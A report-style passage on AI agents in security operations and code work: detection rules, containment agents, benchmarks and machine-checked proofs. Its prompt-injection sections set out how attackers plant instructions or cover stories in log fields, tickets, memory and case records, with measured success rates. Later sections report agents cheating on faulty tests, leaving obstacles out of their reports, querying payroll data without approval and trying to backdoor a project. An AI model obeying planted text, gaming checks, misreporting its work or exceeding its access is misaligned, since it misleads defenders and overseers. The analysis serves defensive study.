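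Berroubache reports that the system cut both the average time to detect incidents and the average time to respond to them by about 40%. It also wrote more than 80 rules and reduced the human work per rule from about three hours to 15 minutes. These are the operator's internal figures, measured against its previous system, and he gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the rules. He calls the design a current production pattern, but CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026), apparently about the same system at Orange Innovation, describes it in June 2026 as still in development, with a rollout underway. The saving in labour is plausible, but the 40% figure needs confirmation from outside the company.

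A rule that misses attacks is harder to notice than one that is too broad, because analysts soon complain about a flood of false alarms. If a rule is too narrow, or looks for "src_ip" in logs that use "sourceAddress", it raises no alerts, just as if there were no attack, and the SOC believes it is covered against a technique it can't detect. The reviewer's traffic check doesn't reveal the problem, because a rule that never matches affects no traffic. Test cases help more, but when one agent writes both the rule and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

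A more reliable check is to run the attack and see whether the rule fires. Botelho (2026), in *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2*, had Claude examine a malware sample without running it and write eight detection rules. Claude then set up a disposable Windows machine and ran the malware on it. Four rules did not fire. Claude investigated and rewrote them, and all eight fired on the next run. The cloud computing cost $0.36, so cost is little reason to skip the test. Botelho works for LimaCharlie, whose platform he was demonstrating, and he tested only one sample. Rules tuned to one sample may miss its next version, and the exercise didn't measure how often they would flag harmless programs.

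GreyNoise, a threat-intelligence company, tests models in a similar way in its AI Cyber Index, launched in November 2026 with 46 models. It runs each model's rules against recorded data in which it has already labelled the attacks. A SOC can do the same with its own logs, and should repeat the test whenever a log format changes, because the change can stop a rule from matching even if nobody has edited the rule.

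### Enriching, recommending and acting

Vendors use "response" for three kinds of work with very different risks. An agent can enrich a case, which only adds information such as the owner of a computer or the reputation of an address. It can recommend an action for an analyst to carry out, or it can carry out the action itself. Google Cloud publishes a reference design in which agents enrich a case and then wait for a person's approval.

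| What the agent does | Cost if it is wrong | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds information to a case | An analyst follows a false trail or closes a real case | Yes, but they can't recall data sent to an outside service |
| Recommends an action | An analyst approves a harmful or incomplete fix | Yes, until someone carries it out |
| Ends sessions and forces a password reset | An employee has to sign in again and may lose unsaved work | The old password is gone, but access returns within minutes |
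| Disables an account | An employee can't work, and automated jobs that use the account stop | Yes, within minutes of someone noticing |
| Isolates a computer | One person loses a laptop for a while, or a whole department loses a server | Yes, though interrupted transactions may need repair |
| Blocks a network address | Customers or suppliers who share the address lose access | Yes, by removing the block |
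| Deletes files or rebuilds a machine | The company loses data, and investigators lose evidence | Only what is in a backup |

A reversible action can still do harm. An administrator can re-enable an account in a minute, but a doctor may have been unable to open a patient's record in the meantime. The harm also depends more on the target than on the command, since the same click may isolate a receptionist's laptop or the payroll server. Berroubache's policy accounts for this by listing sensitive equipment for which proposals never run automatically.

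Even when a person decides whether to act on a model's recommendations, they may not notice what the plan leaves out. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the disk contents of ten compromised machines, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. The models had to report what had happened and write a repair plan. Three other models graded the responses against checklists drawn up by security experts. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4% across detection and planning, and no model found and planned fixes for every problem on even one machine.

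Every model scored lower on planning than on detection, by as much as 34.7 percentage points for GPT-5.5. The agents tended to propose the obvious first fix and leave out the rest. On one machine, the intruder had guessed a password, installed cryptocurrency-mining software, and hidden ways for it to survive in three places. A plan that only deleted the mining software would appear to work at first, but the software would come back.

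An agent needs more certainty to act alone than to escalate. In the previous section's SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, AIDA would escalate about 127, of which about 117 would be harmless. An agent that disabled an account for each escalated alert could lock out more than a hundred innocent people a day to stop ten attacks or fewer. But waiting is also risky, because an intruder in a mailbox can send fraudulent invoices within minutes.

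Blackpoint Cyber (2026), which runs a SOC for other companies, released a commercial agent in July 2026 that contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. According to the company's *The Clock Is Ticking*, a machine-learning filter first removes noise. The agent then acts only on patterns such as a suspicious login or a new inbox rule, and only when its confidence is above a set threshold. Anything below the threshold goes to an analyst. The agent takes only actions that staff can reverse: it suspends the account, forces a password reset and disrupts active sessions. It also records its reasoning. People disagree about whether an agent should take even these steps without asking someone first.

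Blackpoint Cyber says the agent contains an attack in under two minutes on average, and in 21 seconds at best. Before it could act, the agent ran in shadow mode alongside analysts until its recommendations consistently matched theirs. The company doesn't say how often they matched or how many accounts the agent has wrongly suspended, and without the second figure customers can't weigh the speed against the disruption. Its two announcements, published on the same day, also differ on the training data, with one mentioning evidence from hundreds of breaches and the other from thousands.

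Suspending the account is also not enough on its own. In the password-spraying case, it would lock the intruder out of the mailbox but leave the rule that forwards invoices to an outside address in place. Unless someone deletes that rule before the employee gets the account back, the forwarding will resume.

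## How attackers reach a triage agent through the logs it reads

Prompt injection usually requires the attacker to get planted text in front of a model. In a SOC, defenders log attackers' activity and pass the logs to a model, which makes log-borne prompt injection possible. For example, an attacker can attempt a break-in with a web request that also includes a sentence telling the model that the request was an authorised test. The injection can work even when the break-in fails, because a SIEM also records refused logins and blocked requests.

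The SOC can't simply delete the attacker's text, because that text is often the evidence. A SQL injection attempt, for instance, may show up only in the web address the attacker requested.

### The fields an outsider controls

| Field in the log | How an attacker fills it |
|---|---|
| Web address | Requests a page, which doesn't have to exist |
| Browser name (user agent) | Changes one line in the request |
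| Submitted data | Types into a form or sends a file |
| Attempted username and domain | Fails to log in |
| Name in a DNS query | Looks up an invented name on the company's servers |
| Email headers and body | Sends an email |
| Program path and command line | Runs a program on a machine they have already entered |
| Reason given for emergency access | Uses a stolen employee account |

Only the last two require a foothold inside the company.

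In LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a consultant at the security company planted instructions in the browser name of a web request and in the username of a failed server login. Both times, the model's summary gave a false source address, as instructed, and did not mention the change. LevelBlue later repeated the test with failed Windows logins. The consultant had expected a 20-character username limit, but Windows logged 120 characters there and another 120 in the domain field. The summary then named the payroll workstation as the source of the logins, which would send an analyst to the wrong machine. Microsoft decided the long fields did not need an immediate fix. These were single demonstrations on unnamed models, so they show the attack is possible but not how often it works.

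Tenable (2025) found the same weakness in a commercial product, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains log entries to the people who run cloud systems. The assistant followed instructions in a browser-name field, which users could see only by opening the full log entry. SecurityWeek reports that Google has since fixed the flaw.

A SIEM may shorten or reformat a field before an agent reads it, which could break a planted instruction. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, examined which fields still steer an agent after passing through a production SIEM, but its abstract gives no figures.

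### Forty-eight tests on one model

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often prompt injection through logs works. They had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini label log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. For each task, they generated 120 malicious and 80 benign artificial entries. The malicious entries included SQL injection, credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords in bulk) and attempts to run commands on a server. In each malicious entry, they planted text in one randomly chosen field that an attacker could control.

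They tried four kinds of injection:

- A direct override tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and call the entry benign.
- A persona hijack falsely claims authority, for example that of a SOC administrator who has already approved the activity.
- Context manipulation forges the structure of the log, with a fake end marker followed by a fake verdict.
- An obfuscated payload makes the instruction look like encoded data.

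They tested each kind of injection with no defence and with each of three defences. The first puts tags around every field and tells the model that the contents are untrusted. The second adds a filter that removes suspicious phrases. The third uses the tags without the filter and restricts the output to fixed labels or prewritten sentences. Four injections, four defence settings and three tasks gave 48 conditions.

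Direct overrides never changed a label, and they corrupted at most 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. Obfuscated payloads never worked. The other two kinds succeeded far more often:

| Defence | Labels: false authority | Labels: forged structure | Summaries: false authority | Summaries: forged structure | Recommendations: false authority | Recommendations: forged structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
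| None | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% | 34% | 39% |
| Tags | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% | 11% | 37% |
| Tags and phrase filter | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 8% |
| Tags and restricted output | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% | 20% | 10% |

With 120 malicious entries per condition, most of these rates have a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points.

Across all four injections and three tasks, the average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with restricted output, the best result of the three defences. These averages make the model look more resistant than it is, because two of the injections hardly work and a sensible attacker wouldn't use them. For the other two, false authority and forged structure, the average is 50.5% with no defence and 23.5% with restricted output. The phrase filter does about as well against those two, at 22.5%.

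### Why summaries are easier to corrupt than labels

Labelling an entry takes one decision, but summarising it also requires the model to choose which facts matter, what to leave out and how certain to sound. Planted text can influence each of these choices. When Pandey and Bhujang tested forged structure with no defences in place, they recorded no explicit benign labels in the summaries, but 96% of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitor that looked only for benign labels would have missed these failures. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since a summary could fail in several ways and a label in only one.

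Restricting the output to an approved list doesn't solve the problem, because the model reads the planted text before it chooses an answer. The text can still mislead it into picking the benign sentence. For labels, restricted output did worse than tags alone against false authority, at 33% compared with 15%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model with only two choices follows the forged authority more often, but this explanation is doubtful because they also list "suspicious" as a permitted label.

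The percentages may not carry over to a working SOC. The attacks in the artificial logs were easy to recognise, since the model never labelled a malicious entry benign when the injection was a direct override or an obfuscated payload. The model also had no tools, so it couldn't check whether an administrator had approved anything. Finally, gpt-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. Its behaviour differed so much from predictions based on earlier research that extrapolating to current models would be unwise.

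### Newer models and agents with tools

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, found higher attack success rates on three production models, averaging 83.4% without defences. Their benchmark has 12,847 log entries, including 2,569 with planted text meant to hide activity, create false alarms, steal information or take over the output. Attacks that split an instruction across several entries, to evade filters that check one entry at a time, still succeeded 76.4% of the time. Filters, firmer instructions and output checks together reduced the success rate to 8.4%.

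Fixed instructions planted in logs are much less effective against the newest models. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network and let two Google models close alerts. Fixed instructions caused Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, the cheaper model, to close one attack case, but Gemini 4 closed none. Canale then used another model as the attacker. It wrote text for fields an intruder would control, checked whether the triage model closed the case, and tried again.

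Flash-lite wrongly closed 19 of the 46 attack cases before the attacker had planted any text. Of the rest, it closed 22% at the attacker's first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 wrongly closed 4 of 28 cases before any text was planted and 17% of the rest at the first attempt, and the next three attempts did not raise that figure. An outsider usually can't see an agent's verdicts, so the first-attempt figures are more realistic. At those rates, a SOC using flash-lite would probably miss more attacks because of the model's ordinary mistakes than because of planted text.

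The successful texts were cover stories, not instructions. One described a program as a debugger that engineers had authorised for an urgent repair. Telling a model to treat every field as data doesn't help much against this, because the model can treat a false statement as data and still rely on it. The agent would have to check the story against a record that the attacker can't edit.

Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, tested agents that could act on what they read. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 each handled 40 simulated incidents, with tools to search logs, read emails, isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. Barnes counted an attack as successful when an agent's tool call used a detail, such as a machine name, that appeared only in text the attacker had planted. Crude attempts to override the agent's instructions succeeded in 0% to 7% of cases, while text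 written to fit the incident succeeded in 15% to 25%. This measure misses cases where the text persuaded an agent to do nothing, which is often what an intruder wants.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as debugging agents, which fix faults rather than triage alerts. The models read cloud logs containing planted commands, many of them disguised as repair steps. Llama 3.3 70B executed the planted command word for word in 86.2% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Microsoft's injection filter caught one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts outside a log.

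Four months later, the security start-up Tenet reported a 90% success rate against Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code, a coding agent. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes how the attack works. The attacker sends a web request with a browser name that looks like a security scanner's finding about the company's domain settings, and the company's firewall blocks and logs the request. Someone then asks an agent to review and fix the logged problems. If the agent can edit the domain settings, it changes them so that the company's web and email traffic goes to the attacker. Shah used a fixed set of texts, whereas Tenet could tailor its attack to one set-up, which may explain much of the difference in their results. A SOC should not treat a score of 0% on a fixed set as proof that a model is safe.

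An attacker can also use an agent's powers to disrupt the company. Nguyen tested eight scenarios on a deployed detection system in which a model controlled the firewall. Without defences, planted log text caused a harmful action in three scenarios, and in one of them the system blocked its own network gateway. The test covered only one model and one installation. Agents may also overreact with little manipulation. In Barnes's incidents, which all contained planted text, GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action 82.5% of the time.

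### Whether alert volume favours weaker models

A SOC with many alerts has reason to choose a small model, which is cheaper and faster. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) says a typical company's SOC may receive more than 17,000 alerts a week. At the prices Canale paid, assessing each one once would cost about $20 a week with flash-lite and $200 with Gemini 4. Few SOCs would accept a weaker model to save $180 a week, but the saving is larger when an agent makes many calls per alert or reads raw logs. Flash-lite also takes 0.9 seconds per alert, compared with 6.1 for Gemini 4.

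Privacy may be a stronger reason to use a small model. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* points out that some organisations may run small models on their own machines to keep security data internal. Small models can also look good enough in accuracy tests on logs without planted text, as Qwen3.5 9B did in AIDA's results.

Evidence is mixed on whether smaller models are less resistant to planted instructions. Canale's comparison suggests they are, but Shah found that Claude Opus 4.6, the larger of the two Claude models, executed planted commands in 8.8% of runs, while Sonnet executed none. Emerging Evaluations Project tested five small models as log summarisers, using planted text that told them to refer the analyst to the attacker's email address. Phi-3 Mini, the smallest, obeyed in only 2.4% of runs on average, compared with 26.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Phi-3 Mini may just be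 worse at following any instructions, which would also make it a poor analyst.

In that test, the number of logs affected the success rate more than the choice of model did. Attacks with one poisoned entry among ten succeeded in 60.4% of runs, but no attack with 100 logs succeeded in more than 1.2%. In one of the 100-log tests, the search step never passed the poisoned entry to the model. A SOC can't rely on the volume of its logs for protection, because a good investigation narrows thousands of entries down to a few suspicious ones, and the attacker's entries are likely to be among them.

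### Floods and decoys

An attacker can also overload a SOC without fooling the model. Wei and colleagues cite the breach at the American retailer Target as a case where the company had alerts from its security vendor but was overwhelmed by noise. An agent can make this worse if it reliably escalates alerts that are easy to trigger. AIDA escalated nearly every web-scanning alert, so an intruder could run a noisy scan as cover. At the same rate, 200 such alerts would cost the SOC about $22 to process with AIDA and, at ten minutes each, take 33 hours of analysts' time. Grouping alerts from one address would help unless the attacker used many addresses.

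In Canale's simulation, one detection system found 62% of attacks within a limit of ten false alarms a day, but only 32% after the company's staff and traffic grew tenfold. This was ordinary growth, and a deliberate flood could do more damage because the attacker can choose its timing and content.

Seymour also lists "denial of analysis", in which planted text stops an agent from reaching any conclusion. A SOC agent that refuses to read a hostile log entry should pass it to an analyst, because otherwise the refusal has the same effect as a dismissal. Defenders can also use prompt injection against an intruder's own AI agent, as in context bombing, a technique from the security company Tracebit discussed in Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026).

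### Intelligence feeds, tickets and emails

Triage agents also read text from outside the company's own logs. When an agent looks up an address in a threat-intelligence service, it may receive a description that a stranger wrote. An attacker could plant instructions in that description or supply false information, such as a report that lists a software-update server as malicious. The evidence for this route is thin. In TechNadu's *GrafanaGhost Exploit Exfiltrates Sensitive Grafana Business Data via Indirect Prompt Injection*, Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, says that research has shown injection through data feeds, but she was speaking of AI systems in general.

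Emails are a more direct route, because an agent that triages phishing has to read messages that attackers wrote. *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (Patel, 2025) also identifies ticket notes as a route. A note in an internal ticket looks more trustworthy than a web request, but the ticket may quote a customer's message or an error report, and the agent can't always tell who wrote which part.

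### False entries in memory and case records

Planted text can do more damage if the agent stores it. *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (2025) describes an attack in four stages: injection, storage, trigger and execution. The attacker's instruction may stay unnoticed in memory until a later event activates it. The paper's examples come from general AI platforms such as Poe and Grok. In a SOC, an attacker could plant a note that marks a server as harmless, and the next alert from that server could be the trigger.

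Case records can also carry an attacker's text from one agent to the next. Tenet showed this with Sentry, a service that collects software errors. Sentry's own agent read a fake error report and repeated the attacker's "fix" in its analysis. A second agent followed that analysis and ran the attacker's program. A SOC that passes a triage summary to an investigation agent creates a similar chain. AIDA's roles are separate but share one ledger, so they would all read any text planted there.

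### Stealing what the agent can read

Some intruders may want to read the agent's data more than they want to influence its verdict. They could learn from case notes which of their machines and stolen accounts the SOC has found, and many agents can read much more than that. Patel describes an AI analyst at a large financial firm that queried HR and payroll data without approval during a phishing investigation. No attacker was involved. The agent had a vague instruction to gather context about an employee, and its permissions were too broad. Patel doesn't name the firm, so outsiders can't check the account.

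CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* describes an attack that Noma Security found on Grafana, a widely used monitoring tool. Planted text made Grafana's AI assistant send company data to an outside server through a flaw in how the tool displayed images. Grafana has fixed the flaw but disputes its severity. According to daily.dev, Grafana says the assistant warned users and the attack needed significant user interaction, while Noma says it ran silently and needed almost none.

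## Agents that write, review and repair code

A SOC may never find out whether an alert its agent dismissed was a real attack. Developers can check much of an agent's work within minutes, by running tests or reproducing a crash. But each of these checks has a gap:

| Task | What checks the output | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Tests, then a maintainer | Faults in cases that nobody tested |
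| Reviewing pull requests | Usually only the maintainer's own reading | Flaws that the maintainer also overlooks |
| Sorting bug reports | An attempt to reproduce the fault | Real faults that are hard to reproduce |
| Finding vulnerabilities | An input that crashes the program | Flaws that never cause a crash |
| Writing patches | The crash stops and the tests still pass | The same flaw elsewhere in the code |
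| Proving properties | A small program that checks every step of the proof | Anything the stated property leaves out |

### Writing code that a maintainer would accept

Most coding benchmarks rely on tests. SWE-bench Verified, long the best known, gives an agent a bug from a real project and counts it as fixed if the tests pass. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike human contributors, they couldn't revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

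*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It tries to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge each solution. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) describes a harder version, released in October. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They wrote a weighted list of criteria for every task and marked some as blocking. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero.

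The tasks deliberately leave part of the job unstated. A prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code, and the agent is expected to find and fix the same bug in a neighbouring part as well. This separates models that look similar on easier tasks. Between versions 1.1 and 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while that of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. A team that picks a cheaper model because it does nearly as well with careful instructions may find that it falls short when they are vague.

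In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. The score includes partial marks, so it is not the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge. A solution can't score above 100%, so at least 49.1% of the solutions must have passed every blocking criterion. The share that passed is probably higher, since few solutions are likely to earn full marks.

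Neither METR's result nor the FrontierCode score measures how often agents write code with a security hole. A maintainer may reject a harmless change for its style, or accept one with a flaw that is hard to see. Merged code is also an imperfect standard. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and checks of those reference solutions often found subtle errors. In one case, a checking agent found a vulnerability in the project's own code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

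### Reviewing changes and sorting reports

A developer can reject a review agent's mistaken comment, but when the agent misses a flaw, there is no comment to prompt a check, and the maintainer may read the change less carefully because the agent reported no problems.

Agents have found flaws that experts missed. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in Lean, a widely used program for checking mathematical proofs. The security firm Trail of Bits found the bug, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. But one such discovery does not show how many other flaws the agent overlooked. A team can measure how often an agent misses flaws by planting known ones in a set of code changes and counting how many it reports.

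Other reasons to keep a person reading code changes are that an outsider can hijack a review agent through the text of a pull request, and that the pull request's author may itself be an agent with harmful aims. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a frontier model tried to put a backdoor into an open-source project, and a person who read the change raised the alarm, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

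Sorting bug reports is easier to check, provided the report includes a way to reproduce the fault. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) gives an example from zkSecurity, which sells an AI code auditor. The auditor examined OpenVM, software that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly, and reported a missing check that would let an attacker forge some of those proofs. The report included a small demonstration, so staff needed only a quick look to decide that it was worth passing on. They still had to confirm that an attacker could exploit the flaw, work out which projects it affected and handle the disclosure. OpenVM has since fixed the flaw.

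Reports without a working demonstration are harder to assess. An agent may fail to reproduce the fault because it used the wrong version or settings. If it closed the report because of that failure, it would be making the same mistake as the triage agents that dismissed alerts after an empty search.

### DARPA's challenge as a baseline

Fuzzing, the most established way to find vulnerabilities automatically, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it crash. The crash shows that the fault is real, and developers can reproduce it. Agents can make fuzzing more effective by reading the code and choosing inputs that are likely to reach a weak spot.

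DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this combination in its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams built systems that searched for flaws and repaired them without human help. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the challenge, calls the final in August 2025 the largest evaluation of autonomous vulnerability analysis. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects written in C and Java, with 54 million lines of code between them. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results:

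| | Planted flaws | Real flaws the organisers had not planted |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 63 | Unknown |
| Found | 54 (86%) | 18 (6 in C, 12 in Java) |
| Patched | 43 (68%) | 11 patches |

Some reports give a total of 70 planted flaws, a figure that DARPA later corrected. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% and patched 25%. All these results combine the work of every team, so a company that installs just one of the systems will probably find fewer flaws.

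DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any one successful result, such as a demonstrated flaw, a patch or an assessment of a bug report, so the figure is not the cost of a repaired vulnerability. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws they found. They often duplicated each other's work, so a single user would probably pay less per flaw. Language models accounted for $82,000 of the total, and other computing for the rest.

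After the competition, DARPA paid finalists to apply their systems to important open-source projects. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the systems had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time this programme ended in March 2026. Models have improved a great deal since the final, so the final's numbers probably understate what agents can do now.

### Flaws that never crash the program

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break rules specific to one program. Developers often don't write these rules down, and a program can break them while otherwise running normally. If an online shop lets a customer use the same voucher twice, for example, no fuzzer will detect the bug, because the program has done nothing that looks like a failure. A bug oracle is a check that recognises a failure. A crash works as an oracle for almost any program, but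 a logic bug may not cause one.

Anthropic tried four ways of using models to find logic bugs, first on bugs that developers had already fixed and then on current software. The simplest methods worked best, as did the simplest of the five common designs tested in ALERT-BENCH.

More preparation can still help when the software is unusual. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden, a system that resembles OpenVM and has its own programming language and almost no developer tools. Over six months, agents built the missing tools, including a decompiler and a program that searches the code for suspicious patterns. The tools found an input that Miden failed to check, which would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds. Like the OpenVM flaw, this missing check could let a forgery through without crashing the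 software.

To confirm a logic bug, someone has to know what the program was supposed to do. Chaliasos and Pham call their auditor's output a candidate finding until a person has validated it. As agents produce more candidates, maintainers may spend more time checking them than it took to find them.

### Writing patches

An agent can test a security patch by rerunning the input that caused the crash and then the project's tests. The patch passes these automatic checks if the program no longer crashes and the tests succeed. In DARPA's final, the teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Some patches were a single line, and one was more than 300 lines long.

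The teams patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, or about 80%. DARPA's figure of 68% is the share of all 63 planted flaws. All 11 of the teams' patches for real flaws were for Java code. They supplied none for the six real flaws in C, one of which the project's maintainers had found and fixed at the same time. For three of the 11 patches, the team had no input that demonstrated the flaw, so it couldn't test the repair by repeating the crash.

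Andrew Carney, who managed the challenge, saw signs that finding a flaw can help a system patch it. This is plausible because a system that has just crashed a program has the input that triggered the crash and the location of the failure. An agent that starts from someone else's written report may have neither.

A patch can stop a crash without fixing the flaw that caused it. It may reject the one input that triggered the crash but leave the faulty calculation in place, or repair one function and miss a copy of it elsewhere. FrontierCode's maintainers wrote criteria for this problem, and the repair plans in SecRespond had the same weakness. A maintainer who reviews an agent's patch should ask where else the same mistake could occur.

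### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Tests and fuzzing cover only the inputs that are tried, whereas formal verification covers every allowed input. An expert states precisely what the program must do, then writes a proof that it does so, in steps small enough for a computer to check. Writing these proofs is a good task for a model that is sometimes wrong, because the checker rejects invalid proofs no matter who wrote them.

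Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating system kernel. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

Anthropic's project started from existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software. Each test feeds generated data into a library through an entry point to check that the library doesn't crash. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, Anthropic turned this check into a formal statement that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude then wrote a proof, which was checked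 by the core of Rocq, an established proof checker. The work covered 239 entry points and took a few weeks. Where Claude found a bug, it could patch the library and prove the patched version safe, but users get that guarantee only if they install the patch.

These are strong results about memory errors, which have caused many serious vulnerabilities. They don't cover logic bugs, since a library can accept a forged certificate and still exit normally. They also leave out any code that the 239 entry points don't reach, which could be a lot because there are only about two per library.

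The proofs are also limited to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V chips, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. A version compiled for an ordinary server's chip is a different program, so the proof doesn't automatically carry over to it.

Any proof also depends on the software underneath. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzzing test that ran a verified version of zlib, a common compression library, and found a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, in the Lean runtime, which the program ran on. The Lean bug that Ilunga describes could make a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem appear with the usual check marks, although the small core that checks Lean proofs was not at fault. Neither bug affects Claude's 239 proofs, which use Rocq, but software that those proofs depend on could have a similar fault.

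### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

A checked proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a set of simple coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no postcondition, a statement of what must be true of the result. For these, Dafny checked that the program was well formed and would finish, but not that its answer was right.

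Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification. A postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference, so the more serious problem is that 94.7% of the programs had no postcondition at all. A buyer who saw only the 99.1% figure would not know this.

A postcondition can be too weak to rule out incorrect programs. Suppose, for example, that the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result of zero or more. A program that always returns zero satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Vempaty and colleagues tested their own system, which requires every proof to refer to a specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. On the second set, which was much harder, only 7.8% of all attempts succeeded from start to finish.

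Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as models make proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with that choice, but the results above support their argument. The property in Claude's no-crash proofs is simple enough for a person to understand, whereas a full specification of a payment system would be much longer, and a mistake in it would be easier to miss.

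Writing a specification can be worthwhile even when nobody finishes the proof. Tolmach and Klaus cite a case in which the head of Claude Code asked Opus 5.5 to write a formal specification of part of Anthropic's software, which led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs. They consider this a good way to find bugs, though it doesn't show that the remaining code is correct.

### Omitted obstacles and forbidden shortcuts

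Agents can also mislead the people who rely on them when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. However, they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

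An omission of this kind can do harm in security work. Suppose an agent has to patch a vulnerability and confirm the repair, but the file with the crashing input is missing. If the agent writes the patch and reports only that the job is done, the maintainer will probably assume that someone has tested the patch.

Agents may also cheat on the tests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade special treatment of the test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it gave the faulty test's input special treatment to pass that test, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer only for that input.

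Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a file showing its teammates' submitted code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A teammate's example was not the only cause. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file for three models:

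| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. This result doesn't show which company's models are safer, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were also impossible to complete honestly, which is less common in real projects. But real projects do have faulty tests, and an agent told to make every test pass faces a similar problem.

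It is less clear whether agents keep cheating on new work. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. Among new agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, close to the baseline. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

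### When one agent reviews another's code

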